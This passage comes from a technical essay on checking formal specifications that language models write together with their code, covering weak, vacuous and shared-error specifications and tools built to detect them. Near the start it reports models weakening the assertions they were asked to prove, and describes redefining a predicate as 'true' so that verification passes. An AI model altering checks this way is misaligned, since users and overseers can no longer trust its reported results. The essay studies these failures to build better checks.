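If an attempt fails, the model is given the reason and tries again. With GPT-5.5 and up to 20 attempts per task, AxDafny verified 56.4% of 250 competition problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5 alone.

The first check is necessary because, as on VeriContest, models sometimes change what they are supposed to prove. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models C programs containing assertions, which are statements that must be true at a certain point in the code. The models had to add the specifications needed to prove these assertions. They changed the program or its assertions in 9% to 73% of outputs, depending on the model and dataset. Excluding these outputs lowered the measured success rate by about 20%. Many changes were harmless, but one model replaced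 the requirement that every array element be 0 with one that allowed some elements to be 1.

Comparing the text of the clauses cannot detect every kind of weakening. The model can leave the line `ensures IsMax(a, m)` unchanged but redefine `IsMax` as `true`. AxDafny relies on the second language model to detect this. An added precondition could also go undetected because the first check looks only for missing clauses, so the benchmark separately forbids any change to the supplied specification.

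*Verified but Vacuous* also credits AxDafny with checks for missing and always-true postconditions. AxDafny's developers did run such checks, but on the benchmark's own specifications before the experiment, and found neither fault. A language model compared the specifications with the original problems and flagged 14 of the 250 as wrong, all of which the developers corrected. One draft had represented a set of chosen objects as a list but did not forbid duplicates.

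They also replaced the code with programs that always return a constant or an empty result. None of these programs verified in the 234 cases where the test applied. The test would have exposed the ladder specification, since a program returning 0 satisfies it. It would not expose the postcondition `m in a`, because no constant is an element of every list.

### What a cheap check can stop

A syntactic check examines a program's text or structure without analyzing its meaning. The table shows which of the six failures it can stop.

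| Failure | Can a syntactic check stop it? | A stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | Yes | None needed |
| Postcondition always true | Only obvious cases, such as `ensures true` | Ask the verifier to prove the postcondition for every possible result |
| Postcondition too weak | No | Try wrong results or mutants |
| Precondition too narrow | No | Try valid inputs |
| Contradictory preconditions | Only obvious cases | Ask the verifier to prove something false |
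| Assumption in place of a proof | Yes, if the filter knows every way to write one | Review the remaining assumptions |

To check for contradictory preconditions, Silva and colleagues add a false statement at the end of the code and run Dafny again. If Dafny can prove the statement, the preconditions or other assumptions contradict each other. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a similar test in a commercial verifier, with the example of a number that must be both greater than 2 and less than 1. These tests can miss contradictions because the solver does not always find them.

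Since version 4.4, Dafny has had a built-in warning for proofs that succeed only because the assumptions are contradictory or the program can never reach the point being checked. The warning relies on the solver's ability to report which facts a proof used. If the proof did not need the statement it was meant to prove, one of these two problems must be present. Dafny's developers found that this analysis can add about 30% to verification time, and it can miss some cases.

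The same analysis can list the parts of a program that the proof does not depend on. In a binary search without a postcondition, for example, it lists the statements that return the result, since changing them would not affect the proof. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) describes this as a way to find gaps in a specification.

But a postcondition that is too weak can leave no such sign. With `ensures m in a`, Dafny needs the line `m := a[0]` to complete the proof, so the analysis reports nothing. The preconditions are consistent, and the postcondition rules out many wrong results. The request is the only evidence that the method should have returned the largest element.

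## When one model's misreading enters both specification and code

A specification can be detailed and complete but still wrong. If a model misreads a request and writes the same misreading into both the specification and the code, the code matches the specification and the proof succeeds.

Suppose a shop wants a method that takes 10 off the price of any order over 100. The model reads "over 100" as "100 or more" and writes this:

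```
method Price(total: nat) returns (p: nat)
  ensures total >= 100 ==> p == total - 10
  ensures total < 100 ==> p == total
{
  if total >= 100 { p := total - 10; } else { p := total; }
}
```

An order of exactly 100 should cost 100, but the method charges 90. Dafny accepts the method because the code satisfies the postcondition for every total. If only the code contained the mistake, the proof would fail for a total of 100.

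Checks for empty or weak specifications do not catch this misreading. The postcondition allows exactly one price for each total, so it rejects every mutant that returns a different price for some order. One of the rejected mutants is the correct program, which has `>` in place of `>=`.

### How shared errors reduce the value of a proof

Let *w* be the share of programs that are wrong, *a* the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, and *m* the share of wrong programs that it accepts because the specification misses the error. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is then

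wm / (wm + (1 − w)a)

In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 programs are wrong and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones. The table compares a specification that misses 20% of wrong programs with one that misses 70% because it shares the code's errors.

| | Programs | Accepted, *m* = 20% | Accepted, *m* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong | 200 | 40 | 140 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | | 5.3% | 16.3% |

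Without a verifier, 20% of the programs would be wrong. Verification reduces this to 5.3% of accepted programs if the specification shares few of the code's errors, but only to 16.3% if it shares most of them. The verifier also accepts more programs when more errors are shared, 860 of 1,000 instead of 760, so a higher acceptance rate can go with less reliable code. If the specification shared more than 90% of the errors, accepted programs would be wrong more often than unchecked ones.

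The failure rates of VCG's verified programs on hidden tests also lie between 5.3% and 16.3%, though shared errors are only one possible cause. The value of *m* depends on how often a specification and a program written from the same request are wrong about the same inputs.

### Programs written separately from one description

The oldest evidence on shared errors comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting system takes the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently, because two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on one in a million.

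Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same requirements document and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

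Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. In a questionnaire, the students gave similar answers about which parts they had found difficult.

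Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and its designers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The main result held up when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had agents built on models from several companies do the same task in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed all 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these 48 failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

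Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Most of the faulty programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 3.

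The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several different agents. The programs still failed independently often enough for voting to help. A majority vote of three programs failed on about 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program.

### Correlated errors across models

A self-written specification and its code are less independent than the students' programs, since they come from one model and often from one conversation. Even different models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

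| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The random baseline overstates the effect, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But whether two models agree because of similar training or because the question is misleading makes no difference when one is used to check the other.

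*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. This is weaker evidence because the outcomes alone can make errors correlate. For example, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

For code, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 models on 224 competition problems. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is

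F₁F₂ / T

If two programs fail independently and each fails 5 of 20 tests, they should share 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 failures on average. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than this formula predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, 71.8% did. The formula assumes that all tests are equally hard, so some of the excess comes from hard tests that many programs fail.

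Programs from the same model had more similar failures than programs from different models, and the difference was about twice as large on edge cases. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Stronger models failed less like other models, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result, but their study counts identical wrong answers, while this one counts tests that both programs fail, even with different wrong results. Both studies found more similarity within a company or model than across them, which is relevant here because the same model writes the specification and the code.

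These experiments compare programs with other programs, or answers with other answers. The link between a model's own specification and its code is harder to measure, but in *SWE-Proof*, specifications from unresolved issues failed an audit much more often than those from resolved ones.

### Specifications that copy faulty code

The specification can also repeat the code's errors if the model sees the code first. The model may then describe what the code does instead of what the user asked for.

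*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* tested this with 903 faulty C programs written by human programmers. Three models wrote specifications from the requests and the faulty programs, without being told that the programs were faulty. A faithful specification should make verification fail. When the verifier accepted a faulty program, the researchers labelled the specification "misled" if it followed the code's wrong behaviour and "weak" if it required too little.

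| Model | Faulty programs accepted | Misled | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69 | 36 | 33 |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's misled specifications were for simple programs. Programs without branches or loops had 17 misled and 12 weak specifications, and programs with branches but no loops had 21 misled and 13 weak ones. Few faulty programs with loops passed verification, partly because proofs involving loops are difficult.

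The automatic labels are rough. They depend on how often a specification's run-time checks fail on test inputs. But if a program provably meets a specification, those checks should fail only on inputs that the precondition excludes. Some specifications labelled "misled" may therefore only have a precondition that is too narrow, and a specification that exactly copies the code's fault could be labelled "weak". The researchers also labelled 150 specifications by hand and found 48 misled and 27 weak.

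People wrote the faulty code, so the models could not have put their own misreading into it. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of seeing the code. Only 4% to 9% of the programs were accepted, but rejection often had nothing to do with the fault. The researchers classified the specification as correct for only about a quarter of the programs.

Tests have the same problem. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and asked each model to write tests for its own programs. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model was asked for them after the code in the same conversation, and 25% when it was asked in a new conversation that contained only the task description.

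Tests written from the description detected the faulty behaviour more often than tests written with the code in view, even though they often triggered it less frequently. They detected more because they specified the right result. Giving the models the task description along with the code raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect of seeing the code.

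### What writing the specification first can fix

A model that writes the specification before the code cannot copy a mistake from the code into the specification. This is a good reason to write the specification first, even though doing so does little to improve the code.

In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, hiding the code from the model reduced the share of missed faults only from about 86% to 75%. Not all of the remaining misses came from shared misreadings, since some tests lacked an input that exposed the fault. The researchers had also selected the faults that were hardest to detect.

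The model has to write the whole specification, not just plan it, before seeing the code. In the C study, the researchers also had the models work out the preconditions and postconditions from the request alone, then write the final specification with the code in view. This raised the number of correct specifications only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts.

Writing the specification first also reverses the direction in which an error can spread, because the model then sees the specification when it writes the code. In the shop example, a model might misread "over 100" when writing the specification but read it correctly when it starts on the code. The verifier would reject the correct code for charging 100 on an order of 100, and if the specification is frozen, the model could pass only by making the code wrong.

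### Giving the test writer the true specification

If the problem is how the model interprets the request, better information should help more than changing the order of the steps. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) tested this with small Python tasks whose requests left out some of the required behaviour. One task was to limit a number to a range from *lo* to *hi*. The request did not cover the case where *lo* is larger than *hi*, but the researchers' specification required an error.

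A model wrote the function from the request alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code and, if any failed, repaired the function in a separate step. The researchers scored the final function with a hidden set of tests. In the main comparison, Sonnet wrote the tests from either the researchers' specification, given as a list of rules, or only the request and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases.

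On eight tasks, the specification raised the share of correct programs by 38 percentage points, from 62% to 100%. The gain was the same for code from Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. When GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash did all the work themselves on a set of 12 tasks, they gained 28 and 19 points, respectively.

The researchers also varied what the test writer received, using 30 faulty programs from Haiku and Sonnet.

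| Given to the test writer along with the request | Faulty programs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0 |
| An instruction to list the behaviours first | 2 |
| An instruction to test edge cases | 18 |
| The specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The specification as rules, with one test per rule | 30 |

The information in the specification mattered much more than its format. A plan the model made itself had almost no effect, which fits the argument that a model cannot recover missing facts by restating a request.

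The size of the gain depends on the setup. When Haeri and Ghelichi repeated part of the experiment through a different service, the same test writer caught all 30 faulty programs without the specification. Other test writers still caught up to 50 percentage points more with it. The gain also disappeared on HumanEval+, whose tasks are well specified: tests based on the specification caught 13 of 22 faulty programs, and tests based on the request caught 14.

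#### With a flawed specification

A self-written specification would sometimes be incomplete or wrong, so the runs with flawed specifications are more relevant here. When the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught 6 of the 30 faulty programs instead of all 30. The remaining tests were accurate, and a user could not have told from them that rules were missing.

In another run, the researchers added a wrong rule that matched the fault, such as one requiring an empty list for a negative number that should cause an error. The tests still caught all 30 faulty programs, but 15 of 87 tests now expected a wrong result. This flaw is much milder than a shared misreading, because the correct rule was still on the list and the faulty program still failed its test. A model that misreads a request would probably write the wrong rule in place of the correct one.

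The researchers also had Sonnet write the rules itself from the request. Tests based on these rules caught 47% of the faulty programs. For the range task they caught none, because Sonnet wrote a harmless rule for the case where *lo* equals *hi* and no rule for the case where *lo* is larger, which the code had also left out. Asking Sonnet to focus on errors and boundaries raised detection to 100%, but the tests then rejected 33% of the correct programs. One invented rule made a Roman-numeral converter reject lowercase letters, which the true specification allowed.

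Wrong expectations can also damage the code. In a task to write a duration as text, the true specification required leaving out units with a value of zero, so an hour was "1h". Without that rule, the test writer expected "1h 0m 0s", and the repairs moved the code toward this answer. None of the resulting programs were correct, whereas all of them were when the test writer had the specification.

A true specification also protects tests from the influence of faulty code. When Haeri and Ghelichi showed the test writer 24 faulty programs, the tests based on the specification still caught all 24. Tests based on the request alone caught 7 when the code was hidden and none when it was visible.

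### Whether specifications and algorithms fail differently

One reply is that comparing two programs gives only weak evidence about comparing a program with its specification. A postcondition states what the result must be, while an algorithm computes it, so a model may get one right and the other wrong.

The mistake about circles supports this reply. A natural postcondition would require the program to answer yes exactly when some circle of the given radius contains all three points. This condition does not mention the circle through the points, so the proof would fail for the faulty programs. A postcondition that used the formula for that circle would repeat the mistake. In other cases, a model got only the code or only the specification right. GPT-5, for instance, wrote code that correctly replaced every period with "[.]" but gave it a postcondition that no result could satisfy. The verifier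 would have rejected that program, so the disagreement would at least have been visible.

Writing the conditions in a different form from the code does not help when the model lacks a fact or has one wrong. Knight and Leveson made a similar point about an earlier experiment in which one person had written specifications in three languages. They called the specifications' independence "syntactic only".

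Zietsman (2026) reports small experiments in which models reviewed code with planted errors and had no specification. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. In a later experiment, the code swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. In all five of its reviews, Claude wrongly stated that the swapped values were the official ones. Gemini found the error every time. None of the four systems tested found a violation of a rule about medical diagnosis codes. The experiments tested review rather than specification writing, and the errors were chosen to be obscure. But a model that accepts the swapped fuel reserves as correct would probably write the same values in a postcondition.

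The reply therefore seems right about slips in an algorithm but not about misreadings, missing cases and false beliefs. How much a proof helps depends on which kind of mistake is more common. Suppose a specification fails to catch 10% of programs with slips and 90% of those with misreadings, and the verifier again accepts 90% of correct programs. The table shows the results for 1,000 programs if a better model makes fewer slips but just as many misreadings.

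| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with slips | 150 | 10 |
| Programs with misreadings | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong before verification | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Share of wrong programs that the specification misses | 30% | 77% |
| Wrong among accepted programs | 7.7% | 5.2% |

The better model's accepted programs are more reliable, but verification contributes much less to their reliability. Verification removes more than half of the weaker model's error rate but less than a sixth of the better model's, even though the specifications are equally good at catching each kind of mistake.

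Haeri and Ghelichi's results suggest that strong models may already be close to the second column on small tasks. The researchers found no faults in 45 valid solutions to tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm. On the eight tasks with unstated requirements, however, even Opus 4.8 wrote a correct program only 54% of the time. The researchers deliberately left requirements out of these tasks, so the figures do not show how common such omissions are in ordinary requests.

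## Ways to check a specification that has no reference answer

A benchmark can compare a model's specification with a reference, but someone who asks for a new program has no reference. They have the request, the code and perhaps a few examples, and they can ask a model for another answer. Each check below compares the specification with one or more of these. If the same model wrote both things being compared, both can contain the same misreading of the request, and the check can miss it.

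### Agreement among the description, the specification and the code

Clover, an early system by Sun and colleagues, takes a description in ordinary language, a specification and a program. It accepts them only if six checks pass. In one, Dafny proves that the program meets the specification. In the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three parts from another:

- From the specification, it writes a new program, which must return the same results as the original on five inputs.
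- From the description, it writes a new program, which must pass the same comparison.
- From the description, it writes a new specification, which Dafny must prove equivalent to the original.
- From the specification, it writes a new description, and then judges whether this matches the original.
- From the program, it writes a new description and makes the same judgement.

One of Clover's checks tests whether the specification contains enough information for GPT-4 to write a new program that gives the same results as the original. Clover changes the method's name to `foo` so that the name doesn't reveal the task. If the specification of the maximum requires only `m in a`, meaning that the result is one of the elements, GPT-4's program might return the first element, and its results would differ from the original's.

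Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs. It accepted 45 of the correct versions in a single run, and 52 when each check had ten tries and needed only one success. They also made four wrong versions of each program, each with a different kind of error, and Clover rejected all 240, even with ten tries per check. For two of the four kinds of error, the table shows how many of the 60 wrong versions each check rejected with ten tries.

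| Check | Specification too weak | Code and specification agree, but contradict the description |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny proves the code | 0 | 0 |
| Specification → code | 16 | 27 |
| Description → code | 4 | 55 |
| Description → specification | 60 | 60 |
| Specification → description | 13 | 27 |
| Code → description | 0 | 40 |

Rebuilding the specification from the description worked best because Dafny accepts only a logically equivalent version. The comparisons of two descriptions were lenient, and GPT-4 often overlooked missing information.

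The researchers planted the errors in the last column themselves, and GPT-4 read the description correctly when it rebuilt the specification. The column therefore doesn't test for misreadings shared by both specifications. A model that misread a request the first time could easily do so again.

In another experiment, which comes closer to self-written specifications, GPT-4 wrote both the code and the specification from the description, with 20 attempts per task. At least one attempt was correct for 41 of the 60 tasks. Clover accepted a correct attempt for 39 of these 41 and never accepted a wrong one. This is encouraging, but the tasks were simple and each description allowed only one result for each input, so there was little to misread.

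Sun and colleagues also ran Clover on 50 Dafny programs that other people had translated from Python, 17 of which were outside its scope. Clover rejected 9 of the remaining 33, and 6 of those 9 had errors. In five, the description contradicted the precondition, and in the sixth, the postcondition was trivial.

### Whether the specification allows more than one answer

A postcondition that is too weak often allows several results where the task has only one. Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one result for every valid input, and weak if it allows two or more for some valid input. For a postcondition Q, a strong specification must satisfy the following for every valid input *x*:

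Q(*x*, *y*₁) and Q(*x*, *y*₂) ⇒ *y*₁ = *y*₂

Whether a specification determines the result depends only on the specification, so a tool can check this without the request. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) includes such a check. It takes an arbitrary result that satisfies the specification, calls the method, and has Dafny try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny uses only the method's contract to reason about the call, so the proof can succeed only if the contract determines the result.

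DafnyCert, the tool by Silva and colleagues, calls the method twice instead. For the maximum, a simplified version of its check looks like this:

```
method Check(a: seq<int>) returns (m1: int, m2: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m1 == m2
{
  m1 := FindMax(a);
  m2 := FindMax(a);
}
```

Under the full specification, both results are elements of the list and no element exceeds either of them. Therefore *m1* ≤ *m2* and *m2* ≤ *m1*, so the results are equal. Without the clause that no element exceeds the result, only `ensures m in a` remains. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], this weaker contract allows *m1* to be 3 and *m2* to be 5, so the proof fails.

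#### Proving that a specification is weak

A failed proof does not show that the specification is weak, because Dafny may have failed to find a proof that exists. One method in the study returned the sums of neighbouring elements in a list. Its specification was strong, but Dafny needed a hint to prove that two lists with the same length and elements are equal.

DafnyCert therefore also looks for direct evidence of weakness, in the form of a second program that meets the same specification but returns a different result on a valid input. For the weakened maximum, the program that returns the first element is enough, with [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] as the input.

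To find such evidence, DafnyCert makes mutants of the original program and keeps those that Dafny accepts. It then runs them on a sample of about 200 valid inputs and compares the results with the original's. A separate validator rechecks any evidence it finds, so a user has to trust only the validator and Dafny.

Silva and colleagues ran DafnyCert on 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks. It settled 91.3% of them automatically, proving 515 of the 587 strong specifications strong and 3,055 of the 3,323 weak ones weak. The researchers settled the rest with additional work. DafnyCert took a median of 2.6 seconds to prove a specification strong and 35 seconds to prove one weak. Zeng and colleagues' check proved 453 of the strong specifications strong, but it cannot prove that a specification is weak.

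Existing labels were often wrong. A language model wrote the specifications in VeriEquivBench, and the benchmark labelled each one strong or weak according to the step that generated it. Among files with a single method, DafnyCert's evidence showed that 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. People labelled the other benchmark more accurately, but across its 218 methods they still labelled 19 weak specifications as strong.

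Counting surviving mutants would have been a poor substitute for these proofs. DafnyCert computed a mutant score for 72 methods that had strong specifications but that it could not settle automatically. In 61 of them, at least one mutant passed verification. Because a strong specification allows only one result, any such mutant must behave exactly like the original.

#### What a strong specification can still get wrong

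Some tasks have several right answers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that returns a position where a value occurs in an array. For the value 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3], positions 0 and 3 are both right. A faithful specification allows both, so it counts as weak. A specification that requires the first occurrence counts as strong but is too strict for this request.

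The check also ignores inputs that the precondition excludes. If the precondition for finding the maximum allowed only one-element lists, `m in a` would be a strong specification.

Most importantly, a strong specification can describe the wrong task. The shop's contract is strong because it allows only one price for each order total, but it wrongly sets the price at 90 for an order of exactly 100. Silva and colleagues found a similar case among the human-labelled methods, where the specification allowed only one result, which did not match the description.

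Zeng and colleagues had the same problem when they asked models to write both code and specifications for difficult new tasks. GPT-5 did best, but its code and specification determined the same results on only 2.65% of tasks. Many of these matching pairs solved a simplified version of the task. Current models would probably pass this check much more often, but it would still not show whether they had solved the user's task.

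### Strengthening a specification to see what it leaves out

Experts also write specifications that are too weak. In 2022, Notional Finance discovered a flaw that allowed double spending in a verified smart contract, a program that manages money on a blockchain. People had inspected the specification without noticing that part of it was vacuous.

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, looked for such errors in six systems that people had verified, including a library for Amazon's encryption tools, a logic solver and a file server. They found ten specification bugs, with at least one in each system. Their framework combines three techniques:

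- An automatic check warns when the specification does not tie a result to the input.
- Developers write small proofs about particular cases, to test whether the specification requires the result they expect or allows one they do not want.
- A program changes the specification and reruns the existing proof on the unchanged code.

The third technique changes the specification, whereas ordinary mutation testing changes the code. Suppose a specification for a maximum function mistakenly joins its two conditions with "or". Changing "or" to "and" makes the specification stronger, and the proof for the correct code still succeeds. The code therefore does more than the original specification required, and the difference between the two versions shows the developer what might be missing. The tool ignores changes that weaken a postcondition, because any existing proof would still hold. For preconditions,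 it tries weaker versions, which can show that the original is too narrow.

A developer still has to judge each difference. For example, code that searches an array from left to right meets a stronger specification that requires the first occurrence, but the request may allow any occurrence.

The method depends on the code being better than the specification. Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge that if both contain the same error, there may be no stronger version of the specification to reveal it. They describe this as rare, but it should be more common when one model writes both.

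### Examples and tests

Examples of correct results can add information that the model did not produce. HumanEval requests contain an average of 2.87 examples. *DeCon* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had models write postconditions for these tasks, ran each one on the examples, and discarded any that rejected a correct result.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Different postconditions written | 1,698 | 671 |
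| Wrong, according to HumanEval's tests | 671 | 275 |
| Wrong ones that the examples removed | 539 | 194 |
| Share wrong before the check | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| Share wrong after the check | 11.4% | 17.0% |

Checking against a few examples of correct results removed 80% of GPT-3.5's wrong postconditions and 71% of GPT-4's, where "wrong" means that the postcondition rejected a correct result. Such examples cannot show that a postcondition is too weak. For instance, a postcondition that only requires the result to be true or false passes every example for a yes-or-no task.

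Yu and colleagues checked postconditions against the examples, then used the remaining ones to remove faulty test assertions that models had written. With GPT-4's postconditions and GPT-3.5's assertions, this kept 96.2% of the correct assertions, compared with 63.2% when they skipped the check.

#### Proving a test from the contract

The same example can expose a weak postcondition if the verifier has to derive the result from the contract. Here is a test for the maximum:

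```
var m := FindMax([3, 1, 4, 1, 5]);
assert m == 5;
```

Dafny tries to prove the assertion using only the contract of `FindMax`, without running the code. The assertion follows from the full specification, but not from `m in a`, which would also allow 3.

Tests of this kind can detect all four faults, provided that some of them are supposed to fail:

- If a postcondition is too weak, Dafny cannot prove the expected result.
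- If a precondition is too narrow, Dafny rejects a call with a valid input.
- If a postcondition is too strict, Dafny proves something the request does not guarantee, such as that the search for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3] returns position 0.
- If a precondition is too wide, Dafny accepts a call with an invalid input.

Faria and colleagues used such tests on 110 Dafny programs. They removed the specifications and proof aids and had models write them again from the code, its comments and the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, run in parallel with feedback from Dafny, produced annotations that passed verification for 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts.

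The researchers then compared the contracts with expert-written ones, and 106 of the 110 were logically equivalent. The other four matched the code but not the description: three had too wide a precondition and one had too strict a postcondition. Tests that were supposed to fail exposed all four, and Claude corrected them. The ordinary tests had also caught seven attempts in which the code verified against a weak or missing postcondition.

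These results show how well good tests can work, but the conditions were favourable. The models received correct code, and the researchers had refined most of the tests by hand to reveal faulty specifications. If a model wrote both the code and the tests, the tests could contain the same misreading of the task.

Tests also cover only the inputs someone chose. This postcondition passes the test above, but it requires nothing for any other list:

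```
  ensures a == [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] ==> m == 5
```

A strength check would catch it, because the contract allows many results for other lists. The two checks work well together because the strength check covers all valid inputs but cannot show which task the user meant, and the user's examples give some information about that. In the shop example, a test that an order of 100 costs 100 would expose the misreading. If the only tests were orders of 50 and 150, the faulty contract would pass both checks.

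### A second specification in a different language

Without examples, a system can generate the specification several times and compare the results. The simplest method is voting, which groups equivalent specifications and picks the largest group. It fails when the most common specification is wrong.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which voting picked the wrong group of specifications. The task is to find the last position in a list whose element is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, the model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote a correct specification five times, but eight other attempts shared the same error of always allowing −1, even when such a position existed.

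Their method tries to stop the model from repeating an error by making it write the specification in two unfamiliar languages:

1. The model writes ten specifications in standard logical notation.
2. A program cuts these into fragments and uses the fragments as building blocks for two new languages. Both languages can express all ten specifications, but each specification has a different structure in the two languages.
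3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A solver compares them, and the system accepts a specification only if it is equivalent to one in the other language.

The researchers compared this with voting and with round-trip checking. In round-trip checking, the model translates a specification into ordinary language and back, and the solver checks whether the meaning has changed. They judged correctness by running tests and mutants. The table averages results across three model settings: GPT-5.4 mini, and Qwen3.6-Flash with and without extended reasoning. LiveCodeBench contains harder competition problems.

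| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that were correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 64.6% | 37.5% | 52.0% | 18.5% |
| Voting | 73.3% | 33.1% | 48.8% | 20.2% |
| Two languages | 29.8% | 50.8% | 8.8% | 46.6% |

(The shares of correct specifications give each task with an accepted specification equal weight.)

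Specifications accepted by the two-language method were correct more often than those accepted by voting, but about half were still wrong. The method also accepted nothing for most tasks. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that voting accepted correct specifications for roughly 24% of HumanEval+ tasks and wrong ones for about 49%, compared with about 15% each for the two-language method. The two-language method is therefore useful when a wrong specification is worse than having none.

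The new languages reduced shared errors only modestly. When two specifications in ordinary notation were both wrong, they were equivalent 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench. For wrong pairs from the two languages, the rates were 21.9% and 5.7%. Both languages start from the same ten initial specifications, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the ten had been correct.

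The design of the languages still mattered. In a simpler version, where the researchers built each language from a different half of the initial specifications and did not require different structures, the average share of correct specifications per task fell by about a third. The full method used 1.4 times as many tokens as voting and 2.5 times as many as the round trip.

Disagreement between the languages can also reveal an ambiguous request. One HumanEval task asks whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but does not mention an empty word. All ten specifications in one language required the answer yes for the empty word, while eight of ten in the other required no. The comparison cannot show which is right, but it identifies a specific question for the user to answer.

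The models in this study were small, and writing specifications in logical notation is difficult for them. Stronger models should produce correct specifications more often, but their remaining errors could be just as consistent from one attempt to the next.

### Comparing the specification with the request, clause by clause

A model can also compare the specification with the request directly. In Clover, GPT-4 gave a single yes or no for two whole descriptions and often missed omissions. The check in VeriGen-C, the system by Wang, Sun and colleagues, is more detailed. It starts after the verifier has accepted a program, and has three steps:

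1. Fixed rules reject a contract with no clause about the task itself, such as one that only rules out memory errors. Like VCG's binding check, this step depends on the contract's form.
2. A model splits the request into clauses and labels each one as covered, missing, contradicted or ambiguous, together with the matching part of the contract.
3. Fixed rules turn these labels into a decision to accept or reject.

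The check rejected 51 of 298 programs that the verifier had accepted. In 17 of them, the contract contained nothing specific to the task. In the other 34, the contract contradicted the request or was unclear.

An expert also judged all 298 contracts without seeing the check's decisions, and agreed with the check on 290 (97.3%). But most contracts were acceptable, so this figure is a weak measure of how well the check detects bad ones. The expert rejected 51 contracts. The check had accepted four of these (about 8%), all of which contradicted the request.

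The acceptance standard was also low, since a contract needed to cover only one branch or direction of the required behaviour. For the maximum, `m in a` would probably pass because it relates the result to the input. A stricter rule could require a contract to cover every clause, but the model would still have to interpret each clause correctly. If it also read "over 100" as including 100, it would mark the shop's faulty contract as covering the request.

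### Which check catches which failure

The last column of the table shows what information each check adds beyond what the model already had. The request does not count, because the model read it before writing the specification. An example from the request can still help, because running or proving it does not depend on the model's interpretation.

| Check | Postcondition too weak | Postcondition too strict | Wrong precondition | Misreading shared with the code | Information from outside the model |
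|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild each part from another (Clover) | Usually | Usually | Usually | Only if the model reads the request correctly the second time | None |
| One result per input (DafnyCert) | Yes, if the task has one right answer | No | No | No | None |
| Strengthen the specification (IronSpec) | Often | No | Sometimes, if too narrow | No | A developer's judgement |
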